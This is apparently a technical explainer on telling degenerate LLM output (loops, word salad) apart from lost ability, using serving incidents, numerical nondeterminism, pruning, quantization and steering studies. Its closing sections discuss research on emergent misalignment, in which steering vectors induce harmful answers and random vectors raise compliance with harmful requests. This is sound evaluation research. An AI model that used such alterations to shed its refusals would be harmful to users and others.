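|---|---|---|
| "France" | 96% | 0% |
| "the" | 2% | 50% |
| "French" | 1% | 25% |
| "fashion" | 0.6% | 15% |
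| "Germany" | 0.4% | 10% |

The other four tokens have a combined probability of 4%, so each becomes 25 times as likely when the sampler rescales them to 100%. If the sampler picks "the", the model can recover by writing "the French Republic", and no one will notice. "Fashion" changes the subject but still makes sense, while "Germany" produces a fluent but false sentence. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent the problem, because it would take the second-best token.

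A single lost token may do little harm, but the fault is more likely to occur at least once in a long answer. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being lost, a 300-token answer has a 26% chance of losing at least one. If the chance per token is 1%, that rises to 95%.

A fault that drops the top token would tend to break an established loop, because that token would continue the repetition. Such a fault therefore explains word salad better than it explains a loop.

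Hardware can also corrupt the model's numbers. A soft error is a temporary fault that flips a bit from 0 to 1 or back, for example because of radiation or unstable voltage. Many models use bf16, a 16-bit number format. Flipping the last bit of 0.5 in this format gives about 0.504, but flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flips can also produce infinity or NaN ("not a number"). *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes how such values can spread through a network and lead to incoherent text or an abrupt failure. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) also says that one flipped bit can change a model's final answer.

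A bit flip during one calculation would usually harm only the answers in progress, but one in a stored weight could harm every answer from that server until someone reloads the model. When many people in different places see nonsense on the same day, a software change that reaches many servers at once is a more plausible cause, and a bit flip of either kind is unlikely.

### ChatGPT in February 2024

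On February 20, 2024, a software change that OpenAI described as an "optimization to the user experience" introduced the faulty kernels behind ChatGPT's word salad. Seven minutes after its first public notice, the company announced that it had identified the issue. It reported normal operation about seven and a half hours after that notice.

OpenAI's explanation is a few sentences long and compares the fault to a mistake in translation, in which the model picked "slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens. These numbers are arbitrary labels, so neighboring numbers can stand for unrelated words. If the software had simply been off by one, the output would probably have been ungrammatical as well as meaningless.

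But the description of basketball players as "heroes with laugh lines that seep those dashing medleys" has a recognizable sentence structure and is still roughly about the players. Slightly wrong probabilities would explain this better, because they would let the model pick unlikely tokens that still partly suit the context. OpenAI's account is too brief to settle this, and it doesn't give the share of answers that went wrong.

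### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic gave a much fuller account of three faults that overlapped in the late summer of 2025.

| Fault | Models | Dates | What users could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5, with a fix from September 4 | Worse answers |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 for Opus, to September 2 for Sonnet | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
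| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5, probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From late August, with rollbacks on September 4 and 12 | Answers that went wrong inconsistently |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. It initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

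About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and asking again in the same conversation was a poor way to check for the fault.

The second fault came from a bad configuration on Anthropic's TPU servers. An optimization meant to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. For example, an English answer might contain a Thai greeting. The weights had not changed, and the same models on other companies' platforms did not have this problem.

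### How fixing one bug exposed another

The third fault had a longer history. Anthropic's models compute token probabilities in bf16, but TPUs also work with fp32, a 32-bit format that stores numbers more exactly. The compiler translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. To save time, it could convert some steps to fp32 and leave others in bf16.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 40.11% and 40.06%. Between 25% and 50%, bf16 can only store values about 0.2 percentage points apart, so it rounds both to 40.04%. A step that uses bf16 may then rank the second token first, because the two are tied, while a step that uses fp32 ranks them correctly. Anthropic found that when steps ranked different tokens first, the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

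In December 2024, the company had noticed missing tokens at temperature 0 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in an operation called approximate top-k.

Approximate top-k finds the highest-scoring tokens quickly by accepting some errors among the least likely candidates. Because of the compiler bug, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the highest-scoring token. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the server handled together).

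The bug was difficult to catch because its behavior could change depending on which operations ran before or after it, or on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic wrote a short program that reproduced the bug on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. The company eventually switched to exact top-k and standardized more of the calculations on fp32, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

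### Why finding the faults took weeks

The first fault began on August 5, and Anthropic began releasing a fix on September 4. Its regular tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made failures harder to reproduce.

Small failure rates are easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy test. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and 0.8% of its requests go to a server that always gives wrong answers, its accuracy would fall by only 0.64 percentage points. That is less than the standard error of a 1,000-question test, which is about 1.3 points. A test that bypassed the faulty router could not detect the problem at all. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

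The reports looked contradictory because symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the "apparent absence of unit tests", which are automatic checks of individual pieces of code. Such a test might have caught wrong top-k results on one batch size, but only if it had used the right configuration.

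Some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately saving computing power. The company denied ever lowering quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders can't fully verify that denial, but the Thai characters and the published code for reproducing the compiler bug fit its account well. Anthropic thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

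### Grok Lite in August 2026

The latest of the three incidents has no established cause. On August 19, 2026, people using Grok Lite, a version of xAI's chatbot, began receiving strings of unrelated words. McKay (2026), in *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, reports that a request for a PDF produced a reply beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". A one-word message produced "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". TechCrunch, which first reported the problem, could not reproduce it.

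These examples are much less grammatical than the ChatGPT one. Most of the words are common, as if the model chose each word by how often it appears in English, with almost no influence from the words before it. Corrupted calculations, a damaged model, or software that gave the model a garbled context could cause this. A very high temperature alone seems less likely, because it would also produce many rare words and word fragments.

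One widely repeated explanation is that the text was a "rare temporary generation glitch". The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) presents this as a statement from the company. McKay attributes it to the official Grok account on X, which was replying to a user's complaint, and compares asking a chatbot about its own malfunction to "asking a dog to do math". The rest of the statement recommends starting a fresh chat and apologizes for the gibberish, which also reads like a reply to one person. If the chatbot wrote the statement, it is no better evidence than any other model's explanation of itself.

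The statement also pointed out that xAI's status page listed no incidents, but this means only that the company had not posted one. Some users kept getting gibberish after refreshing the page, and The American Bazaar found no similar reports from people using Grok within X. This suggests a problem specific to Grok Lite, but Grok Lite may differ from Grok within X in its model and prompt as well as its servers.

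One user also found that Grok's source links led to websites about reinforcement learning research. Random token errors would usually produce dead links, so this may have been a separate problem. It is unclear how many people received gibberish, or whether xAI changed anything to stop it.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

TechCrunch's failure to reproduce the gibberish is weak evidence that the fault had ended, because even a server that is working properly can respond differently to the same prompt. Random sampling is the obvious reason, but answers can also vary at temperature 0.

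Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same thing happens when it adds another 4. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

Servers combine requests from different users into batches to use their chips efficiently. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He in September 2025, explains that many kernels split the model's sums differently depending on the batch size. The logits for one person's request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is, although no information passes between users. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one ranks first.

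He tested the effect by asking a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model wrote 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best deterministic version.

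*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also traces the variation to rounding, but emphasizes that parallel calculations can finish in different orders. Horace He argues that this is not the main cause, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. His experiment supports this, since making the kernels' results independent of batch size eliminated the variation.

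Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four models with greedy decoding, using two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In one example, the most likely next word was "know" in one run (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" in another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know"). On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that varied across the configurations for more than 90% of the problems in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

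The same model's answers also varied in length. On the 2024 AIME in bf16, the standard deviation for a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. Pipis and colleagues found that this model looped in 49% of its contest answers at temperature 0, so it may have looped on some problems in one configuration and finished its answer in another. Yuan and colleagues did not count loops, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

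Ordinary rounding differences can change a model's wording, for example from "Queens, New York" to "New York City", but they are not a serving fault. Both answers are correct, and neither is a sign of word salad. Because of these differences, a single retry at temperature 0 can't show whether a failure was real. Repeating the prompt at different times of day is a better test, particularly for a bug that appears only at certain batch sizes.

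Someone who runs the model can also record the software version, chip type, number of chips and batch size. They can run the same request in fp32 to test whether low precision contributed, although full fp32 roughly doubles the memory and time needed. LayerCast, a compromise from Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in bf16 but calculates in fp32. It uses 34% less memory than full fp32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. If a failure disappears after a change, the change may only have altered which nearly tied token the model chose, so the investigator still needs many prompts to show that the original setup fails more often.

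### Signs of a serving fault

A sudden start is often the first clue to a serving fault. The ChatGPT and Grok Lite failures and Claude's corrupted output each developed within a day or so, whereas a model's trained tendency to loop should be present from its release. But a new model version or system prompt can also cause sudden problems, as when the Claude Code changes of spring 2026 set off a wave of complaints without any fault in the servers. A serving fault can also grow slowly, as the misrouting of Claude requests did for more than three weeks.

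Routine monitoring can help date a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints over more than four months, which compared the probabilities each endpoint gave to a single token. The checks found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, but the researchers had no confirmed list of changes to compare them with. One provider told them that it made changes regularly, so a change on the day of a failure is worth investigating but may be a coincidence.

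*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes monitoring services that don't reveal probabilities by using prompts whose top tokens are nearly tied, because even a tiny change to the model can noticeably alter how often each token appears. The monitoring has to begin before the failure, and ordinary changes in batch size may also shift the results slightly.

Failures on many unrelated prompts are another sign of a server fault. If a request for a PDF and a one-word message both produce word salad, the difficulty of the task is probably not the cause. However, a broken chat template, an extreme temperature or a badly compressed model could have the same effect. The absence of such failures is only weak evidence against a server fault, because even a fault unrelated to the prompt may affect only one request in a hundred. At that rate, 20 test messages would all get normal replies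 82% of the time.

Comparing endpoints that offer the same model is more informative. Claude's corrupted output appeared on Anthropic's own API but not on partner platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, which suggested a problem with how Anthropic was running the model. The comparison works best when the tester can send both endpoints the same prompt with the same settings. But two endpoints can have the same bug, as happened when a small share of Bedrock requests went to the wrong servers.

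With an open model, the tester can compare a hosted service with a copy on their own machine. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) develops a statistical test for this purpose. The test can detect a difference in behavior, but the difference might come from compression, further training, an inserted prompt or a substituted model. The tester needs other evidence to narrow down the cause.

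The probabilities of individual tokens can provide the most specific evidence. A tester can feed the strange answer into a healthy copy of the model and record each token's probability given the text before it. The following values are invented.

| Cause | Token in the answer | Probability on the original server | Probability on a healthy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | The next word of the repeated phrase | 99.9% | 99.9% |
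| Wrong arithmetic | A Thai character in an English sentence | 60% | 0.0001% |
| Faulty selection | "Germany" after "Paris is the capital of" | 0.4% | 0.4% |

In a loop, the model gives the next token too high a probability, and a healthy copy will usually do the same. Wrong arithmetic can give an absurd token a high probability, so the problem may not show in the faulty server's own probabilities. With faulty selection, the probabilities are right but the sampler picks a token it shouldn't. In the earlier example, a top-p of 0.99 would keep only "France", "the" and "French", so "Germany" should never appear. One such token close to the cutoff could be due to a rounding difference, but a dozen far outside it would be strong evidence of a fault.

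A single unlikely token doesn't prove a fault, because a working sampler at temperature 1 with no cutoff will pick a 0.4% token about once in 250 opportunities. Outsiders also can't run their own copy of Claude or ChatGPT, and many services don't return probabilities. The check is most useful on the first strange token, because once nonsense is in the context, even a working model may assign high probability to more nonsense. The model may also begin to repeat itself, so a loop at the end of an answer doesn't rule out a serving fault at the start.

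## Telling broken text from lost ability in an altered model

A healthy copy is a good reference for finding a serving fault because its weights match those of the faulty system. Fine-tuning, compression and editing change the weights, while steering leaves them alone and adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs. A model altered in any of these ways may fail a task because it has lost the ability, because it has picked up a new behavior such as refusing, or because it can still do the task but falls into a loop or word salad before it answers.

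Overall accuracy can't separate broken text from lost ability. *RTAQ* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compressed to about two bits per weight in several ways, on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The original model scored 83.0%, while the versions compressed with GPTQ and MC-MoE scored 72.9% and 72.6%. The GPTQ version looped in 12.5% of its answers and got 80.2% right when it finished its reasoning. The MC-MoE version looped in only 5.6% but got 76.1% right when it finished. Broken text therefore accounts for more of the GPTQ version's loss than of the MC-MoE version's, which came more from wrong answers.

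### How pruning leads to loops

Pruning deletes parts of a network, which changes the network's output probabilities, including at points where a loop can begin. *FOCUS & RePAIR* measured how often a Llama model's continuations of Wikipedia text consisted mostly of repeated segments. The model's two pruned versions had already received further training to repair the damage.

| Model | Repetitive with top-p 0.9 | Repetitive with greedy decoding |
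|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Pruned within layers | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Whole layers removed | 15.4% | 63.7% |

The paper separates the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. If *R* is the chance that an answer enters a loop, *ρ* is the highest chance of staying in it at any step, and *ℓ* is the number of steps it must last to count, then

P(repetitive output) ≤ *R* × *ρ*^*ℓ*

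As in Chen and Wang's calculation, the chance of staying in a loop compounds with each step. If 10% of answers enter a loop and a loop counts after 60 steps, lowering *ρ*, the chance of staying at each step, from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the limit on the share of answers counted as loops from 5.5% to 0.5%.

Pruning can make a model more likely to enter a loop and more likely to stay in it. The pruned model may give some probability to tokens that the original nearly ruled out, and picking one of these can lead into a loop. It may also strongly favor one continuation where the original gave similar probabilities to several. Suppose the sampler keeps two candidates, and the original model gives 50% to the loop token and 40% to a token that leaves the loop. The chance of staying is 0.5/0.9, or 56%. If pruning changes the probabilities to 80% and 10%, the chance of staying rises to 89%.

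The evidence that small changes at the start of a loop matter comes from the unpruned model. Changing two tokens where a loop began, using the model's top two candidates, cut repetitive outputs from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding. Some of the top-p improvement may come from resampling the rest of the text. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the drop there is better evidence.

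*Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (Jha, 2026) is a cleaner test of pruning itself. Jha kept 64 of the 256 experts in each layer of Ornith-1.5-122B, a reasoning model, and left their stored weights unchanged. He then compared the pruned model with the original on 120 programming problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

| Version | Solved | Finished but failed | Cut off in a loop | Cut off without a loop |
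|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned, 2-bit | 71 | 5 | 44 | 0 |
| Unpruned, 2-bit | 107 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Unpruned, 4-bit | 110 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The third column assumes that no cut-off answer solved its problem. In another test, none of the pruned model's 45 cut-off answers did. Since the two 2-bit versions differ only in the deleted experts, pruning rather than compression caused the loops here.

The pruned model had evidently lost some ability in addition to falling into loops, even though it solved 71 of the 76 problems it finished. In a later test on 130 new problems, stopping each loop and drawing a new answer raised the number solved from 89 to 104. With the same policy, a version with two restored experts per layer and small trained corrections solved 116, and most of that improvement came from fewer wrong answers rather than fewer loops.

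The damage depends on the pruning method as well as the amount removed. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) compared two methods at the same target of 50% sparsity, meaning that half of the affected values are treated as zero. With TEAL, between 96.4% and 99.2% of answers to mathematics problems consisted almost entirely of repeated text, such as "Wait, no, I." for tens of thousands of characters. With the paper's own method, the rate stayed below 10%.

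### How compression can prevent an answer from ending

Quantization rounds a model's weights to save memory. At around two bits per weight, it often makes it hard for reasoning models to stop generating text. Choi and colleagues reported this problem separately from correctness on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, using a limit of 100,000 tokens.

| Version | Correct | Finished reasoning | Correct when finished | Looped to the limit |
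|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.6% | 97.2% | 79.8% | 1.5% |
| GPTQ | 50.1% | 75.3% | 64.2% | 23.2% |
| MC-MoE | 72.3% | 92.6% | 76.1% | 6.9% |
| GSQ | 66.4% | 84.0% | 77.0% | 14.0% |
| RTAQ | 70.2% | 90.1% | 77.1% | 9.4% |

GSQ's finished answers were nearly as accurate as the original's, while GPTQ's were about 16 percentage points less accurate. These comparisons probably favor the compressed versions, since the problems they finished are likely to be easier on average.

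The model's ability to stop reasoning depended heavily on a few experts. The model has 10,240 experts and uses only a small number for each token. Choi and colleagues found 223 that it used at least 80% of the time just before ending its reasoning, most of which were rarely active before then. Compression methods usually give more precision to the weights that matter most on average over ordinary text, so they can give too little to experts that matter at a single moment. When the researchers blocked the 223 experts in the uncompressed model, the share of GPQA answers that finished reasoning fell from 98% to 60%. Blocking random sets of the same size and similar usage had no noticeable effect.

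Training a compressed model on good solutions may not restore its ability to finish one. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) tested a compressed Qwen3-0.6B that had been trained to continue solutions written for it. On mathematics problems, the model ran out of tokens in 95% of its answers, and 70% ended in repeated phrases. This fits the exposure-bias explanation, because in the test the model had to continue from its own mistakes. Compression doesn't explain every failure, since the original model also ran out of tokens in 27% of its answers and ended 12% in repetition.

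Compression can also reduce ability without disrupting the text. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) compressed two Qwen3 models to two bits. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, although it still closed its reasoning properly in 98% of answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems fell from 92.4% to 17.2%, and it closed its reasoning properly in only 23.6% of answers.

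They checked whether these were different kinds of damage by having the original model write a short plan for the compressed one. The plan improved accuracy by an average of 0.2 points in the group of tests where accuracy had dropped but the text was still orderly, and by 6.4 points where reasoning had become unstable but the model was still partly usable. That supports the distinction, although a plan also supplies some of the solution.

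Many loops begin after the model has found an answer. Alimaskina and colleagues treat these as failures to commit, and loops that begin before any answer as failures to find a solution. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that compressed models had reached the right answer in up to 52% of their failures without giving it as the final one. When Lotfi and colleagues blocked one 3-bit model from producing 50 words and word fragments that express hesitation, its reasoning became 28% shorter and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 6.2 points. But a model that tries many answers will sometimes mention the right one by luck, so a correct answer in the reasoning is weaker evidence of ability than a correct final answer.

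### Weight edits and further training

Editing a weight to fix one problem affects everything else the model uses that weight for, so an edit can stop some loops and start others, as the one-neuron edit by Lazaridis and colleagues did. Jha tried a similar repair on his pruned model, removing the directions in which four attention heads wrote most strongly during loops. The edit raised the number of problems solved from 71 to 81 on the set used to design it. On 124 other problems, the number fell from 74 to 68, and two more answers reached the limit. The fall could easily be chance, but the test gives no sign that the original improvement was real.

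Fine-tuning can reduce repetition and ability at the same time, so measuring only repetition can make a less capable model look like an improvement. Zhang and colleagues trained their byte model to prefer clean answers over repetitive ones. This lowered the share of bad samples from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average output became three times as long. When they first trained the model on its own short, correct answers, accuracy was 92.7%.

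Conversely, a higher score does not always mean that a model has recovered knowledge. Zheng and colleagues found that their training method improved a 2-bit model's mathematics score mostly by reducing repetitive errors, which remained on only 2.4% of questions, so the model may have known no more mathematics than before.

### When steering breaks the text

Researchers often build a steering vector by recording a model's internal activity on two contrasting sets of text and subtracting one average from the other. To steer the model, they add the vector at a chosen layer:

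*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the normal activity, *v* is the vector and *α* is the steering strength. Later layers receive activity that may be unlike anything they processed in training.

The same *α* can be a small change in one layer and a large one in another. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steered stories between calm and stormy weather, therefore measured the length of the added vector relative to the model's normal activity, and tested ratios from 0.05 to 0.5. If the vector is at right angles to the normal activity, a ratio of 0.05 turns the activity by about 3 degrees and a ratio of 0.5 turns it by about 27. The middle layers gave the most control at moderate to high strengths, but coherence fell as strength increased.

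*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found a similar tradeoff when steering a model toward seven types of question. As steering strength rose, the output matched the target type better but scored lower for fluency and format. The paper's graph plots points at or below the fluency cut-off without connecting them to the rest, so readers can see where the text stopped being usable.

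*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence of 49.3 under steering and about 88 when researchers asked for the same behaviors in the prompt. Steered answers were more often repetitive or unrelated to the question. Prompting can fail to produce the behavior, but the network still runs normally.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, gave two small models personas such as "evil", "humorous" and "sycophantic", and steered them by adding a vector at every token of the response. Coherence fell faster when they strengthened a persona than when they pushed the model back toward neutral behavior. Steering only three attention heads produced strong personas with much less damage, so the loss of coherence was at least partly a side effect of where they added the vector.

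Perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, is an unreliable substitute for reading the text. Izawa and colleagues found that it did not consistently track the loss of coherence. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, did rise as a judge found steered text less coherent. But the answers in those tests did not get longer, so counting the ones that reached the token limit would have missed the loss of coherence.

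### Comparing the altered model with the original

The original model must answer the same items with the same prompts, template, sampler and token limit. Changing the sampler can affect ability as well as loops, as Chen and Wang found when DRY lowered mathematics scores, so any repetition penalty should be on for both models or off for both. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), applying a repetition penalty to both versions narrowed the gap between a compressed model and its original, which suggests that repetition had caused part of the gap.

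The token limit should be high enough for the original model to finish. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Alimaskina and colleagues missed much of the damage that appeared at 32,000. At the higher limit, the original model became more accurate, while the compressed model mainly wrote longer answers. For an agent, the token count has to cover the whole task, because the average length of a tool call may look normal. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) notes that a compressed agent can keep making calls of ordinary length without ever finishing.

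Evaluators should score coherence separately from correctness, ideally without knowing which model wrote an answer or whether it is correct. A fluent false statement should pass on coherence and fail on correctness. Loop counts can also miss broken text. In *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026), one pruned model filled all 32,256 available tokens with fragments such as "hungerCreatorsgenerated". The loop detector found little repetition in this model's answers, even though many of them reached the token limit. A results table should therefore have separate columns for loops, other answers cut off at the limit, incoherent answers that ended by themselves, and functional errors. Refusals and off-task answers belong in another column, since they may reflect a learned behavior.

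Fixed-answer scoring tests knowledge without requiring the model to write anything. The investigator supplies a question *q* and several possible answers, then computes the score of each answer *a* from the probabilities of its tokens:

*S*(*a*) = Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Longer answers tend to score lower because their scores include more terms, so it helps to use answers of similar length or divide each score by the number of tokens in the answer. The model generates no text, so it can't loop. If the altered model chooses as well as the original but fails when it has to write, it probably still has the knowledge. The method is less useful for long proofs or programs, and choosing an answer is often easier than producing one.

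Tests with very short answers can reveal a similar gap. When Izawa and colleagues steered their models, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except "hallucination", even at strengths where longer answers broke down. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the problem.

Testers can also force a reasoning model to stop reasoning and answer. Choi and colleagues cut off the compressed model's reasoning at the length the original had needed for the same question, added the token that ends reasoning, and let the compressed model answer. Of the LiveCodeBench failures in which the model had not finished, this recovered 41% for GPTQ and 55% for MC-MoE. In those cases, the compressed model could do the task but had not stopped reasoning to give an answer. The remaining failures don't prove lost ability, because the reasoning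 may have gone wrong before the cut.

It matters which model produces the recovered answer. Alimaskina and colleagues used a "loop rescue" to raise a compressed Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. If the compressed model had stated an answer before looping, their software used that answer. Otherwise, it sent the question to the full-precision model. This is a sensible way to run a service, but the 74.2% partly measures the full-precision model's ability.

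Altering a model in increasing steps helps show which failure appears first. Choi and colleagues compressed their model at two levels, with and without extra precision for the 223 experts involved in stopping.

| Average bits | Extra precision for stopping | Correct | Finished | Correct when finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | yes | 70.2% | 90.1% | 77.1% |
| 2.02 | no | 69.7% | 85.2% | 77.6% |
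| 1.63 | yes | 34.6% | 37.4% | 78.2% |
| 1.63 | no | 22.7% | 28.2% | 61.3% |

In the third row, the model finished barely a third of its answers. It got 78.2% of those right, but that figure doesn't measure its accuracy on all the problems.

Finally, the investigator needs to compare the change with random changes of equal size, such as adding vectors of the same length in random directions for steering, or deleting the same number of randomly chosen parts for pruning. If random changes break the text just as often, the investigator can't conclude anything specific about the component or trait under study from the breakdown. A fair comparison needs several random changes, since any one may happen to be unusually harmful or harmless.

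### An invented example with 200 questions

Suppose the original model finishes all 200 answers and gets 160 right. The altered model loops on 60 questions, finishes the other 140, and gets 110 of those right.

| Questions | Original correct | Altered model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 140 that the altered model finished | 126 (90%) | 110 (79%) |
| 60 on which it looped | 34 (57%) | 0 |
| All 200 | 160 (80%) | 110 (55%) |

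The altered model's overall accuracy is 55%, which is the figure that matters to its users. But this figure understates the model's ability, because it counts every loop as a question the model couldn't have answered.

On the 140 questions where the altered model did not loop, it got 79% right and the original got 90%, so accuracy fell by 11 points even without loops. Comparing that 79% with the original's 80% on all the questions hides the drop. Hard questions tend to cause more loops, so removing the looped answers leaves the altered model with an easier test. The original got only 57% right on the questions where the altered model looped.

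The altered model gives 50 fewer correct answers, 34 on questions where it looped and 16 on questions it finished. Some, all or none of the 34 may reflect lost ability. Suppose the investigator forces an ending on the 60 loops and the altered model then gets 20 right. Its total would rise to 130, or 65%, which would suggest that it had lost ability on some of the looped questions too.

Even the comparison on 140 questions may slightly overstate the altered model's ability. If the model finishes a question in only 3 of 10 attempts, those 3 may be the ones in which its reasoning went well. Sampling each question several times would show how often this happens. It also helps to count both lost and gained correct answers, since a net loss of 16 could be 22 lost and 6 gained, or 16 lost and none gained.

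### Coherence filters in studies of misbehavior

Separating broken text from other failures also matters when researchers study whether an alteration has made a model harmful. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads to harmful behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) turned the effect of such training into a steering vector and added it to the original model.

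They counted an answer as misaligned only if it met a test's standard for harmfulness and another language model gave it a coherence score above 50. They took this measure from earlier work on emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues. Without a filter, a judge might mark gibberish as harmful because it contains violent words or is unhelpful. The filter also prevents a general breakdown from being mistaken for a new tendency to do harm.

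But the filter can hide how often the model broke down. In Cao and colleagues' tests, measured misalignment first rose with steering strength and then declined as the output degenerated. Someone who saw only the misalignment rate might think that stronger steering had made the model safer. The choice of denominator can even reverse the trend, as in this invented example with 100 answers at each strength:

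| Steering | Coherent answers | Coherent and harmful | Harmful share of all answers | Harmful share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Moderate | 90 | 27 | 27% | 30% |
| Strong | 20 | 12 | 12% | 60% |

Between moderate and strong steering, the rate falls from 27% to 12% as a share of all prompts but rises from 30% to 60% as a share of coherent answers. Cao and colleagues divide by all prompts. Dividing by coherent answers alone has the same weakness as dropping loops, because the few answers that remain coherent under strong steering may come from an unrepresentative set of questions. Publishing the number of coherent answers along with both shares would avoid most of the confusion.

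The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. The average coherence in *What Can We Actually Steer?* was 49.3, just below 50, so a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could move many similar answers across the cut-off. Judges may also define coherence differently. Izawa and colleagues counted the absence of hallucinations as part of coherence, so a readable falsehood could score lower, and a filter based on that score might remove some of the false answers a study was trying to count. Repeating the analysis with cut-offs of, say, 30 and 70 would show how much the conclusion depends on the cut-off.

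A single score for an answer can also fail to show that the text broke down partway through. If a model gives clear, harmful instructions and then repeats the last line until the token limit, evaluators need to label the instructions as evidence of misbehavior and the repetition separately as a loop.

### Why broken text is poor evidence of a changed goal

If an alteration gave a model a new goal, we would expect the model to make choices that serve that goal in different situations, including ones where the wording of the prompt doesn't suggest it. Incoherent text doesn't contain such choices. A model steered with an "evil" vector may produce a jumble of threatening words simply because the vector raised their probabilities.

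Only the first copy of a repeated threat could be evidence of a new goal, because an established loop continues whether or not the model has one. To interpret that first copy, an investigator would need to know how often the original model writes the threat under the same conditions.

If a compressed model says that Paris is in France and in the next sentence says it is in Spain, it may likewise have lost track of the text rather than changed what it treats as true. A better test is to score fixed answers to several wordings of the question. Consistently higher scores for "Spain" would suggest that the alteration changed the model's stored information, while higher scores for "France" would suggest a problem with writing the answer.

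Coherent misbehavior deserves more weight, especially when it appears at low steering strengths and on unrelated subjects. Cao and colleagues found harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested, many of them readable and relevant. This is good evidence of a broad change in behavior but weaker evidence of a goal, since an alteration could also have this effect by suppressing the model's habit of refusing. They cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random vectors made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, so fluent answers need a random control too.
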